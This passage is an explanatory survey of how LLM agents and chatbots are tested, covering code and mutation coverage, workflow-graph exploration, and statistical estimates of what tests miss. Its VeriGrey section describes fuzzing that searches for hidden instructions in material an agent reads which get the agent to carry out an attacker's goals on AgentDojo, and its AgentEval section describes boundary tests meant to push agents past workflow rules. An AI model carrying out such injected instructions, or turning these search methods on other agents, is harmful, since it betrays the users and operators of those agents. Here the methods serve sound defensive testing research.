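| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |

The averages weight each agent equally, regardless of size, and without Kimi Code average line coverage would be 39%. The figures reflect only the automated suites that Xiong and colleagues could run, not manual testing or any benchmarks the developers use.

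The number of tests alone doesn't seem to explain the differences. Kimi Code and Roo Code each have around 165,000 lines of TypeScript and between 500 and 600 tests, yet Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of the model-dependent lines and Roo Code's ran 68%. Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's reusable testing tools, which include fake models that return realistic sequences of replies and local servers that imitate real ones. Developers can use these tools to quickly set up unusual situations deep inside the harness. OpenClaw's tests also use many stand-ins for real components, but developers have to build most of them from scratch for each case.

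Mutants survived for two reasons. About 38% of all mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were run without making any test fail. Higher coverage could help only with the first group. For the second, developers need tests that check more of the result. The tests caught a little over half of the mutants they ran.

Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 of the decisions that depend on model output and sorted them by purpose. The tests had produced every outcome for 26% of the decisions, some outcomes for 25% and none for 50%. Decisions about tool requests did better than average, with every outcome produced for 38%, probably because each tool has a fixed format that a test can imitate. The figure was 14% for decisions that coordinate the agent's steps and 18% for those that recover from errors. The gap in error recovery is a concern because users reach this code only when something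 else has already gone wrong. Policy checks, the closest equivalent to the airline's, had the best result, but the tests produced every outcome for only 15 of 30.

The same researchers built a test generator called HarnessTester to fill these gaps. It finds model-dependent code that the existing tests miss and prompts a language model, GPT-5 mini, to write tests that reach it. The prompt includes rules for constructing realistic situations, such as matching each tool result to the request that produced it, and the model can look up definitions in the agent's code. Running HarnessTester for two hours on each agent raised coverage by an average of 26 percentage points for model-dependent lines and 25 for branches.

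The generated tests also found real bugs. Xiong and colleagues collected 250 past bugs that the developers had since fixed and told each test generator which function or class to examine. HarnessTester found 43 of them, compared with 2 for the better of the general-purpose generators on each agent. It raised seven false alarms and cost $1.80 per bug found. On recent versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones, and one received an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. But HarnessTester missed the other 207 past bugs even though it was told where to look, so reaching the faulty code is often not enough to find the fault.

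One of the new bugs shows why. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, removes passwords and other secrets before it saves its history to a file. It removed them from plain text and simple lists, but not from nested lists. No line of code handled that case, so a test suite could have run every line and branch of the function without revealing the leak. HarnessTester found the leak by placing a fake secret in a nested list and searching the saved file for it.

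### When the model chooses what happens

All of this assumes that running more of the code means seeing more of the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that this connection is weak when the model makes the important choices. The loop that runs the airline agent's tools follows the same branches whether the agent cancels a booking and then refunds it, or refunds it without cancelling it.

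Their system, VeriGrey, uses its record of tool calls to guide fuzzing, a method that generates large numbers of test inputs by varying earlier ones. VeriGrey keeps any input that produces a new sequence of calls and creates variations of it. It creates more variations if the input led the agent to call a new tool or make a new transition between tools, so the search gradually concentrates on inputs that make the agent behave in new ways.

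VeriGrey only has to check whether a sequence is new, so it doesn't need a coverage percentage or an estimate of how many sequences are possible. The disadvantage is that, when it stops, nobody can tell from the record how many sequences remain unseen.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The score is the share of the attacker's goals that the agent carried out at least once, with up to 100 runs for each of 97 user tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, a black-box tester scored 37.7% and VeriGrey scored 70.7%. VeriGrey's advantage was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (10.6 percentage points) and Qwen-3 235B (14.1 points). The researchers wrote the black-box tester themselves because the code for the system that inspired it was not public.

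Seeing the tool calls accounts for only part of the 33-point gain with GPT-4.1. VeriGrey also writes better inputs, adapting each one to the task the user has given the agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed this method, the score fell to 44.0%. When they kept it but turned off the feedback from tool calls, the score was 59.6%. This second version is essentially a black-box tester with better inputs, so the tool-call record added about 11 points. The feedback helped most with the hardest goals, which often require many steps, doubling the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%.

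These results support using tool sequences to find out what an agent can be led to do. The airline's engineers would want to record code coverage too, because the two methods are suited to different faults. The leak in Browser Use would leave the sequence of tool calls unchanged, and an agent that refunds the wrong booking may run no unusual code.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A test suite that never runs a check cannot show how that check behaves. But software researchers have argued for decades about whether a suite with 80% coverage is likely to find more faults than one with 60%.

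The best-known sceptical result comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). According to the summary in *Silent Success* (2026), they measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems and used mutants to judge how well each suite found faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate, and they concluded that developers should not use coverage as a quality target. Controlling for size matters because a suite of 500 tests will usually run more code and catch more faults than a suite of 50, even if coverage itself has no effect on fault detection. However, developers mostly raise coverage by adding tests, so holding the number constant leaves out part of how they raise it in practice.

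Other studies have been more favourable. Kochhar and colleagues used the development history of two large systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one and a strong correlation in the other, according to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). Zhang and Mesbah studied assertions, the statements in a test that specify the expected result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that they found strong correlations between effectiveness and both the number of assertions and the amount of code the assertions check. This fits the refund example, where better assertions tripled the mutation score without changing coverage. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes a 2018 study that called the earlier results mixed and advised developers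 to strengthen their oracles along with their coverage.

Language models now write many tests, and the earlier results don't fully apply to them. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the Inozemtseva and Holmes study with about 101,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had a correct version and one with a known bug. When the models worked from the correct code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also had higher mutation scores, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Among suites from the same model, however, the correlation was mostly below 0.2. Coverage was therefore useful for comparing models but nearly useless for choosing between one model's suites. The number of tests had little effect in either comparison.

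When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether their tests would find the bug. This situation is more realistic for an evaluator, who tests a system because it may be faulty. A model that writes tests by reading the code may treat whatever the code does as correct. If the airline's code mistakenly refunds a non-refundable fare, the model may write a test that requires the refund.

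Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often tests trigger faults and how often they detect them. A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program produce a different result from the correct program, and detects the fault if it also flags that result as wrong. They had language models write both the programs and the tests, and assembled suites with the highest line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score they could reach. The suites triggered 33%, 39% and 32% of the faults respectively, but detected only 1–2%. Giving the models the task description when they wrote the expected results raised detection by an average of 6.6%.

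These rates look worse than they would in everyday use, because Hamidi and colleagues chose difficult faults. They discarded 43,272 of about 74,000 faulty programs because almost any test would expose the fault, and kept only the hardest one for each task. Even so, most of the faults that the suites triggered went undetected because the tests expected the wrong answer.

The evidence for agents is thinner. Bhardwaj asserts that suites with higher coverage on all five parts find at least as many faults on average, but the published experiments don't test this. They cover 7,605 runs and mainly report costs, response lengths, delays and changes in behaviour. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. Xiong and colleagues provide better but indirect evidence. When they removed HarnessTester's support for realistic situations, its coverage gains fell by about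 half and it found 15 past bugs instead of 43. However, realistic situations could have improved coverage and bug-finding independently.

### From neurons to prompts

Researchers have also looked for measures that come closer to the model itself. The first well-known one was neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* introduced for neural networks such as those that steer self-driving cars. A neuron here is one small computing unit of the network, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

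```
neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons
```

Code coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. For most of the networks in *DeepXplore*, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. *DeepXplore* therefore searched for inputs that would activate more neurons and also make several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks.

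The analogy with code coverage has weaknesses. Raising the threshold lowers the score without any change to the tests, and a neuron that has been active once may behave differently in combination with others. *DeepXplore* also acknowledges that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. Its search used disagreement between networks as an oracle, so the errors it found are not evidence for neuron coverage by itself. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* warns that neural networks differ too much from ordinary programs for the older findings about coverage to apply to them. Neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internals, so the airline's engineers couldn't use it if they rented their model from another company.

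A newer proposal measures coverage of the written instructions instead of the network. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) study code that a language model writes from a prompt, and measure how many of the prompt's requirements the tests address. They split the prompt into separate requirements. For each test, they ask a second language model whether the test follows from the prompt and measure the model's "surprise", which is high when it gives "yes" a low probability. They then increase the model's attention to one requirement and measure again. If the surprise drops by more than a set amount, the test covers that requirement. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

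One of their examples is a function that should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, but return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. The model's faulty code leaves out the second rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of it, so a third test, with *n* greater than *m*, would find the fault without increasing line coverage. The faulty behaviour in the Browser Use leak also came from missing code. A list of requirements can reveal that kind of gap, which line coverage cannot do because it counts only existing lines.

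Tambon and colleagues found that suites with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect faults, even when the number of tests was the same. The advantage shrank as suites grew. They also asked a language model to add tests to existing suites that had missed a fault. With guidance from prompt coverage, the new tests detected 49% of 88 faults in one set of programming tasks and 57% of 68 in another, compared with 18% and 24% with guidance from code coverage.

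Part of this difference probably comes from the model's inputs. For code coverage, Tambon and colleagues gave it the faulty program with the unrun lines marked, and for prompt coverage they gave it the requirements. The code-guided tests triggered 61% of the faults in the first set but detected only 18%, the same pattern Hamidi and colleagues found. The tasks were short Python exercises, and the method works only with models whose weights are available.

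Tambon and colleagues did not test prompts like the airline's, which are standing instructions to a running agent, but the underlying idea would still be useful there. The engineers count the cancellation prompt as one activated component, but it might contain a dozen instructions, such as offering a voucher before a refund or asking for confirmation before cancelling a group booking. A trace shows that the whole prompt went to the model, even if no passenger in the tests had a group booking. The engineers could list the instructions by hand and write at least one test for each.

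## Mapping a system through its interface alone

Unlike the airline's engineers, who start with a list of components and check which ones ran, an outside tester has to work out what the agent can do from its replies. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* limits the tester to resetting the agent, which starts a new session, and sending it a message, which returns a visible reply.

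Resetting a system between tests is hard because a new chat window clears the conversation but doesn't restore a booking that the tester cancelled in the last one. *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi et al., 2025) compared three programs that write tests for an older kind of chatbot, and found that tests from two of them could interfere with each other through leftover data. The researchers' own program cleans up after each test, for instance by deleting calendar events, but it needs access to the service that stores them. An airline customer has no such access and would need a new booking for every cancellation test.

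### Exploring an agent and drawing the map

AgentEval, the tester that *Mining Workflow Graphs* introduces, begins with a fixed number of exploratory conversations. A language model writes the messages.

The first four conversations have goals fixed in advance. In one, the model asks the agent what it can do and what information it needs. In two others, it carries an ordinary request through to the end. In the fourth, it repeats an earlier request, sometimes in slightly different words, to see whether the agent asks for the same details and reaches the same outcome. Before each later conversation, the model chooses the goal itself by reading all the earlier ones and picking a behaviour that they have not covered well.

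The researchers tried AgentEval on four simulated customer-service agents from a benchmark called τ³-bench. AgentEval had 12 conversations of up to six turns each with the airline, retail and telecom agents, and 16 of up to ten turns with the banking agent, which covers more services. An outsider testing an unfamiliar product may not know in advance that it needs more and longer conversations.

After the conversations end, a language model writes a shared set of labels and gives each turn two, one for what the user did and one for what the agent did. Sharing labels across conversations prevents a change of wording from looking like a new behaviour. For example, an agent may ask for a reservation code in one conversation and a booking reference in another, and both requests get the same label.

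AgentEval then turns each label for an agent's activity into a node, or point, on the map. Whenever one activity directly follows another, it draws an arrow between them, or adds one to the existing arrow's count, and records what the user did in between. It also marks the activities that began and ended conversations.

In one conversation with the benchmark's airline agent, AgentEval gives a customer's ID and asks to see the customer's bookings and cancel one. The agent lists three and asks which one to cancel and why. AgentEval picks one and explains that its plans have changed. The agent replies that the booking is eligible and asks for confirmation, and only after a "yes" does it report the cancellation. In another conversation, AgentEval picks an ineligible booking, and the agent refuses and explains the policy. If both conversations start with the list of bookings, they produce this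 map, with simplified labels:

```
list_reservations
    -- user picks an eligible booking -->     request_confirmation
    -- user picks an ineligible booking -->   deny_and_explain_policy

request_confirmation
    -- user says yes -->                      confirm_completion
```

The request for confirmation is a workflow boundary, a point where a correct agent has to check something before it continues. So far, AgentEval has only tested the agent with a customer who cooperates, not whether the agent would cancel the booking without the "yes".

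The complete map of this agent had 46 activities and 54 arrows. If it came from the standard budget of twelve six-turn conversations, which contain at most 60 steps from one reply to the next, at least 48 of the arrows were observed only once. More conversations would probably have added new arrows. Evaluators can use the number of arrows observed only once to estimate how much is missing from the map.

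Such a map can also contain routes that no conversation followed. Suppose a passenger changes a seat in one conversation and cancels a booking in another, and the agent asks for confirmation both times. If both confirmation requests share a label, the map includes a route from the seat change to a completed cancellation.

### Turning the map into tests

AgentEval writes up to 50 functional tests and up to 50 boundary tests for each agent. Each test has a goal, suggested messages, a turn limit, and visible conditions for passing and failing.

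The functional tests repeat workflows from the exploratory conversations and do not use the map. In one test, a customer asks to cancel a booking and then asks about a second one. The agent passes if it refuses the first request with a reason from the policy, reports that the second booking is in business class and can be cancelled, and offers to cancel it.

For the boundary tests, AgentEval takes the map's nodes a few at a time and has a language model write tests that disturb the workflow near them, for example by leaving out a required step, giving an ambiguous value or carrying on after the workflow has ended. In the cancellation example, a test could send "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation, or keep asking the agent to cancel a booking it has just refused to cancel. If the boundary lies several turns into a conversation, the test first repeats the messages that lead there.

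A language model then runs each test in a fresh session, adapting its messages to the agent's replies. A separate judge decides from the conversation alone whether the agent passed.

### Checking the tests against the source code

An outsider would have a map and a set of tests but no way to tell how much of the agent they cover. The researchers could estimate this because their auditor, a language model with the source code, also had a list of 145 behaviours that the four agents should support. They wrote the list by hand from the benchmark's policy documents. Coverage recall is the share of the listed behaviours that AgentEval's valid functional tests cover.

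| Agent | Behaviours listed | Coverage recall | Distinct boundaries tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 39 | 95% | 46.0 |
| Retail | 31 | 95% | 42.6 |
| Telecom | 30 | 87% | 38.8 |
| Banking | 45 | 72% | 42.4 |

Over five repetitions, the functional tests together covered an average of about 125 of the 145 behaviours, or 86%. For the airline agent, AgentEval needed at most 72 exploratory messages to produce tests for an average of about 37 of 39 documented behaviours. Its recall was much lower for the banking agent, even though it could send that agent more than twice as many messages.

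The auditor calculated recall from the tests as written, before AgentEval ran them. When AgentEval ran them, between 5% (retail) and 19% (banking) of the functional tests were inconclusive, for instance because the conversation never reached the behaviour being tested. AgentEval may therefore have exercised a smaller share of behaviours than the table shows.

The list also contains only documented behaviours, so AgentEval's score would be the same whether it found or missed an undocumented function. A recall of 95% doesn't mean that the tests would activate 95% of the agent's components, because a single tool may serve several behaviours and the documents may not mention a check that nearly always approves.

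The auditor can also make mistakes. Before the main experiments, the researchers compared its decisions on 26 airline tests with those of a human expert. Both marked 94% of the behaviours that either one marked as covered. The researchers made no such comparison for the other three agents.

The auditor also rejected some banking tests because they assumed an account or record that did not exist in the database. An outsider would have missed these errors and counted the tests.

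### Boundaries can be counted but not turned into a percentage

The researchers had no list of boundaries to compare with, so the auditor summarised each valid boundary test by its workflow, the rule at stake, how the test tries to break that rule and the conditions for passing. It then grouped the tests whose summaries matched. Each group counted as one distinct boundary, and the average was between 38.8 and 46.0 boundaries per agent.

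These counts don't show how thoroughly AgentEval tested the boundaries, because we don't know how many each agent has. The airline agent's 46 would be 92% of 50 boundaries but only 23% of 200. The counts also don't show which agent's boundaries AgentEval tested most thoroughly. Each agent had at most 50 boundary tests, and each test could add at most one boundary to the count, so no count could exceed 50. The telecom agent has the lowest count because 19% of its valid tests were duplicates. The banking agent's map had 95.8 activities on average, more than twice as many as any other agent's, so 50 tests were too few to test each activity separately.

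The auditor may also have split similar boundaries into two, since it grouped tests only when they clearly matched.

Someone with the source code and policy could list an agent's rules and calculate the share that the tests tried to break. That share would differ from AgentEval's count, which treats two ways of breaking the same rule as two boundaries. No list of those boundaries could be complete, because a determined customer can always think of another way to break a rule.

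### How much the map helped

To find out whether the map was worth drawing, the researchers wrote boundary tests in three other ways from the same exploratory conversations. The first gave the model only the conversations. The second also picked a random turn for each test to disturb. The third added a written summary of the map but didn't direct the tests at particular nodes. The table shows the average number of distinct boundaries, with the standard deviation over five repetitions:

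| How the model wrote the tests | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations only | 36.4 ± 3.8 | 36.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 5.8 | 39.0 ± 4.1 |
| Conversations and a random turn | 31.2 ± 5.3 | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 28.0 ± 4.7 | 36.2 ± 7.0 |
| Conversations and a summary of the map | 41.0 ± 6.4 | 35.6 ± 6.7 | 36.8 ± 5.2 | 37.4 ± 3.0 |
| AgentEval, aiming at each node | 46.0 ± 6.2 | 42.6 ± 6.2 | 38.8 ± 4.1 | 42.4 ± 3.4 |

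AgentEval had the highest average for every agent, but its lead over the conversations alone ranged from 9.6 boundaries for the airline agent to 0.6 for the telecom agent. The telecom lead is far smaller than the variation between repetitions and could easily be chance. The summary of the map helped only with the airline agent. The benefit seems to come from making the model work through the map node by node, which stops it from writing many tests for the same few boundaries. Random turns did worst because many turns in a conversation are not close to a boundary.

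The set plan for the first four conversations mattered less. When the language model chose its own topics instead, coverage recall was three percentage points lower for the airline, telecom and banking agents and three points higher for the retail agent. The standard deviations were between two and eight points, so these results don't show that the plan helped.

A full set of functional or boundary tests, including the exploration, took less than two hours per agent on average. But all four agents handled structured customer-service requests and ran on the same model. The researchers expect the map to be less complete for open-ended agents, whose conversations follow fewer repeated patterns.

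### Mapping chatbots with TRACER

In *Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles*, Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract a model of a deployed chatbot by talking to it. According to its documentation, their tool, *TRACER*, first sends a few confusing messages to learn the chatbot's fallback, the standard reply it gives when it doesn't understand. If the fallback appears during a later conversation, TRACER rephrases its message, and if it appears again, TRACER changes the subject.

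After each conversation, a language model lists the functions it has found so that later conversations can explore them. By default, TRACER holds only three conversations of up to eight turns each. The model then merges duplicate functions and works out how the rest are related. For a pizza chatbot, the result might be a graph in which the menu leads to a choice between a standard and a custom pizza, followed by drinks and an order confirmation. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the graph would show the topics as unconnected.

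TRACER uses these functions to write profiles for a program that simulates users, and it draws the graph mainly to show people what it found. Its arrows are also less direct evidence than AgentEval's, because TRACER uses a language model to infer the order, while AgentEval draws an arrow only when one activity has followed another in a conversation.

The fallback gives TRACER only weak evidence that a function is missing. Two fallbacks in a row may mean that the chatbot cannot change an address, or only that it didn't recognise either wording. AgentEval's agents may not provide even this evidence, because a language model can answer an unexpected request in many ways.

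Sotillo del Horno and colleagues report that their method, TRACER, accurately modelled the chatbots they tested and that the resulting tests found existing errors. Measuring that accuracy requires a reference list of each chatbot's functions. If the chatbot's files are available, an evaluator can compile this list, calculate the share of functions TRACER found and identify any it reported that do not exist. On a live service run by another company, an evaluator can count the functions TRACER found, try each one and see whether a second exploration adds more, but cannot calculate what share of the service's functions it found without a reference list.

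### Chatbots with a built-in list

Developers of older chatbots often produce such a reference as part of their work. On Google's Dialogflow platform, they define intents (goals a user might have, such as ordering a pizza) and entities (types of information the chatbot recognizes, such as the kind of pizza). Entities often come with a list of accepted values. Intent coverage is the share of defined intents that the tests triggered, and entity coverage is the share of accepted values that the tests used.

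Rapisarda and colleagues measured both for three test generators on seven Dialogflow chatbots with 35 intents and 34 entity values in total. Botium is a widely used commercial tool, Charm rewords Botium's tests to add variety, and CTG is the researchers' own program.

| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Entity values covered | 26% | 26% | 47% |

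These tools had more access than an outsider would have. They took example phrases and accepted values from the chatbots' own files, and the researchers calculated coverage from logs. Even so, the best of them missed a quarter of the intents and more than half of the entity values.

Many of the missed intents handle misunderstandings or depend on something earlier in the conversation. The tools build their tests from phrases the chatbot is supposed to understand, so they rarely trigger its response to phrases it doesn't understand. Similarly, the airline's idle checks are hard to reach because ordinary requests don't meet their conditions.

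CTG covered more entity values because it interacts with the chatbot while generating tests and can try several answers when the chatbot asks for a missing detail. The number of tests mattered less than their content. On a currency converter with three intents, Charm generated 17 tests and the others generated 39 each, but all three tools covered the same two-thirds of the intents. *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025) also describes the three tools' coverage of conversations as limited.

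*Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger comparison of five test generators, including TRACER, on 45 chatbots from three platforms. It would measure the share of each chatbot's intents, entities and conversational routes that each tool covers. TRACER explores a chatbot by conversing with it instead of reading its files, so the comparison would show how much a method without access to internals misses when the total number of intents, entities and routes is known.

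Even these chatbots have parts for which testers have no usable list of what to cover. An appointment chatbot may pass the booking to Google Calendar or to a program in any of several languages, and Clerissi and colleagues consider it impossible to collect code coverage across such varied systems. They plan instead to count the different sequences of operations that the tests trigger, treating a booking for one room and a booking for five as different operations. As with AgentEval's boundaries, the total number is unknown.

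### Eleven components out of an unknown number

The outside tester of the invented airline agent has found 11 components. The engineers know that this is 55% of all 20 components, or 61% of the 18 that passengers can reach, but the tester can't calculate either figure.

This problem would remain even with a longer conversation or a better map. Suppose the engineers had also built nine checks that run only for group bookings, and the tester never asked about a group. Every reply could be the same, but the 11 components would be 38% of 29 instead of 55% of 20. The tester couldn't tell from the conversations which percentage was correct.

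The count of 11 is also uncertain. If the agent refuses a refund, the tester may conclude that a check blocked it, but the refusal could also come from an instruction in the prompt or from the model's own judgement. One message about a cancelled booking may involve three tools, which the tester might count as one. A check that approves a refund may leave no sign in the reply. The tester's conversations might have activated 15 components, of which the tester could identify only 11.

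An outsider can still calculate some percentages, as long as the report states what each is a percentage of. If the airline's website advertises eight services and the tester has completed requests for six, the tests covered 75% of the advertised services. The tester could also report the share of activities on the map that have at least one test, but that figure can be misleading. It may reach 100% even if the map includes little of the agent, and a less thorough exploration would make 100% easier to reach because it would find fewer activities to test.

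If the airline told the tester that the agent has 20 components, the tester could calculate that they had found 55% of them, provided that both divide the agent into components the same way. A full list would be more useful, because the tester could then write conversations aimed at seven of the nine missing components and would know that no passenger can reach the other two.

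## Estimating what the tests never reached

If the airline won't say how many components its agent has, the outside tester can still estimate how many the tests haven't reached. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. A biologist who keeps catching the same few species of beetle has probably found most of those in the wood, but if every second trap holds a new species, there are many more to find.

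### The chance that the next observation is new

*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the standard method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, which reported on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The Good–Turing estimate needs only two numbers:

```
chance that the next observation is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations
```

To see why, suppose we set aside one observation at random. The rest will include another of the same kind unless that kind appeared only once. The share of observations whose kind appeared only once therefore indicates how often one more observation would bring something new.

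Suppose the tester has made 100 observations, each a sign in a reply that a particular component ran. Across these observations, the tester has seen 11 components, four of them once and two of them twice. The chance that the next observation reveals a new component is about 4/100, or 4%.

One conversation can produce several observations. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing and included a version for tests that exercise several parts at once. If the 100 observations came from 40 conversations, and each of the four rare components appeared in only one conversation, the next conversation should reveal about 4/40 = 0.1 new components. The tester would need roughly ten more conversations to find one.

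The 4% is only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the different kinds are. With 100 observations, the true chance is within 52 percentage points of the estimate at 95% confidence. Narrowing that to one point would take about 257,000 observations. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. A result that Böhme cites puts them below 10 points for 100 observations, but that limit is still larger than the 4% estimate.

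The method can still show when an exploration has stopped far too early. Assuming the standard budget, AgentEval explored the benchmark airline agent for at most 60 steps, and at least 48 arrows on its map appeared only once. The chance that the next step would add a new arrow was therefore about 80% or more. However, AgentEval's exploration targeted new behaviour, and ordinary passengers would probably trigger it less often.

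### Estimating the total

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, also uses the kinds seen twice:

```
estimated total = kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)
                = 11 + 4² / (2 × 2)
                = 15
```

By this estimate, the tester has found 11 of 15 components, or 73%. The true total is 20, or 18 that passengers can reach.

Chao1 tends to be too low because it is a lower bound. It works best when the unseen components are about as likely to appear as those seen once. It misses components that are much rarer because they don't affect the counts. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies Chao's method to catalogues of Gregorian chant, therefore treats the resulting coverage as a maximum. The airline tester should likewise report coverage of "at most about 73%".

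Even that is true only on average. If one of the two components seen twice had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 23.5, which is more than the agent has. If it had appeared three times, the estimate would have been 19. With counts this small, misreading a single reply can change the estimate by several components.

The estimates also depend on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studied data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing the data by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each addition left more of the data in kinds with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Similarly, if the airline tester counted seat changes for groups and for individuals as different kinds, more kinds would appear only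 once and the estimated chance of something new would rise.

### What the estimates leave out

The tester estimates that four components are missing, but the actual number is nine. Two are switched off, so no conversation can activate them. Others may run only in situations the tester never creates, such as a group booking. Neither kind can appear in the tests, however long the testing continues.

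Böhme stresses that the estimates apply only to what a particular way of testing could eventually find. A survey of the world's rain forests that left out Madagascar would miss the many species that live only in the forests there. Random tests can miss parts of a program in a similar way. For example, a program may process a file only if it begins with an exact "magic number", which random tests rarely produce.

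Böhme added the estimates to AFL, a widely used fuzzer, and counted each path through the program as a species. This is how they changed during one run on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
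| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, so the early estimate was too high. The formulas assume that the chance of finding each path stays the same, but AFL builds inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths. A tester who follows up on interesting replies breaks the same assumption.

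Böhme then tested six programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each. The estimates generally improved with time, but early ones could be far too high or far too low. On libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths seemed to level off until AFL suddenly found many more. On libxml2, which reads structured documents, the estimated share of paths found was still only 66% after 100 hours. When Böhme extended those runs to 800 hours, the average number of paths found rose from 7,656 to 10,846, so the low estimate had correctly indicated that many remained.

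Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true total for most large programs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating artificial programs whose reachable parts are known exactly, and trying 12 estimators on them. For real programs, it proposes grouping the same results in different ways, such as by 15 minutes and by an hour, and checking that the estimate stays about the same. The airline tester could group observations by conversation and then by day, and distrust the estimated total if it changed much.

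### When no test fails

A tester can also use statistics to limit how often the agent fails. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the "rule of three" puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from asking how high the true rate *p* could be before a clean result became unlikely:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05     gives     p ≈ 3/n
```

After 300 conversations without a failure, the tester can put the failure rate below about 1%. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to 100 failures daily. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

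*Assurances in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate for a similar purpose. If no input has crashed a program, the first crash will be a new kind of result, so the chance that the next input produces anything new is an estimated upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash. After 24 hours of testing libjpeg-turbo with AFL, that limit was 0.8 in a million. The rule of three would give a limit about 30 times lower, because it doesn't count harmless new paths. Both figures are approximate because AFL changes how it chooses inputs as it runs.

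The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that the system stays the same, and that the tester recognises every failure. Running 30 scripted conversations ten times each produces 300 results but covers only 30 situations. Even if all 300 passed, the tester would learn little about how the system handles passengers who ask for something else.

Once tests find failures, developers can fix them and ask how likely a new kind of failure is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing. An ordinary confidence limit assumes that the developer chose the number of tests in advance. A developer who instead checks after every test and stops at the first good result may have stopped during a run of lucky results.

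The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below, say, 10%. Each session without one increases the winnings, and each new kind reduces them. For 95% confidence, the developer can stop testing once the winnings reach about 20 times the original stake. The developer can check the winnings after every session without weakening the guarantee.

Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had helped identify 538 kinds of failure. Drawing sessions at random, they needed an average of 3,045 to establish that the chance of finding a new kind was below 10%. The chance was only about 15% at the start, so this was a lot of testing for a modest claim. The method also treats trivial and disastrous failures alike, although a very rare failure can do the most harm.

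### When tests differ from real use

Evaluators often choose difficult or unusual inputs on purpose. This helps them find faults but makes the results a poor guide to how often those faults will occur. Evaluators who know how the tests differ from real use can reweight the results. For example, if group bookings make up 5% of real conversations but only 1% of tests, each group test should get five times its original weight. Li and colleagues build such a correction into their method. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of requests that the tests leave out altogether.

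Simulated users help only as far as their designers can anticipate how real users will behave. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India with simulated patients based on real conversations. Real conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones, so the paper describes monitoring after release as necessary.

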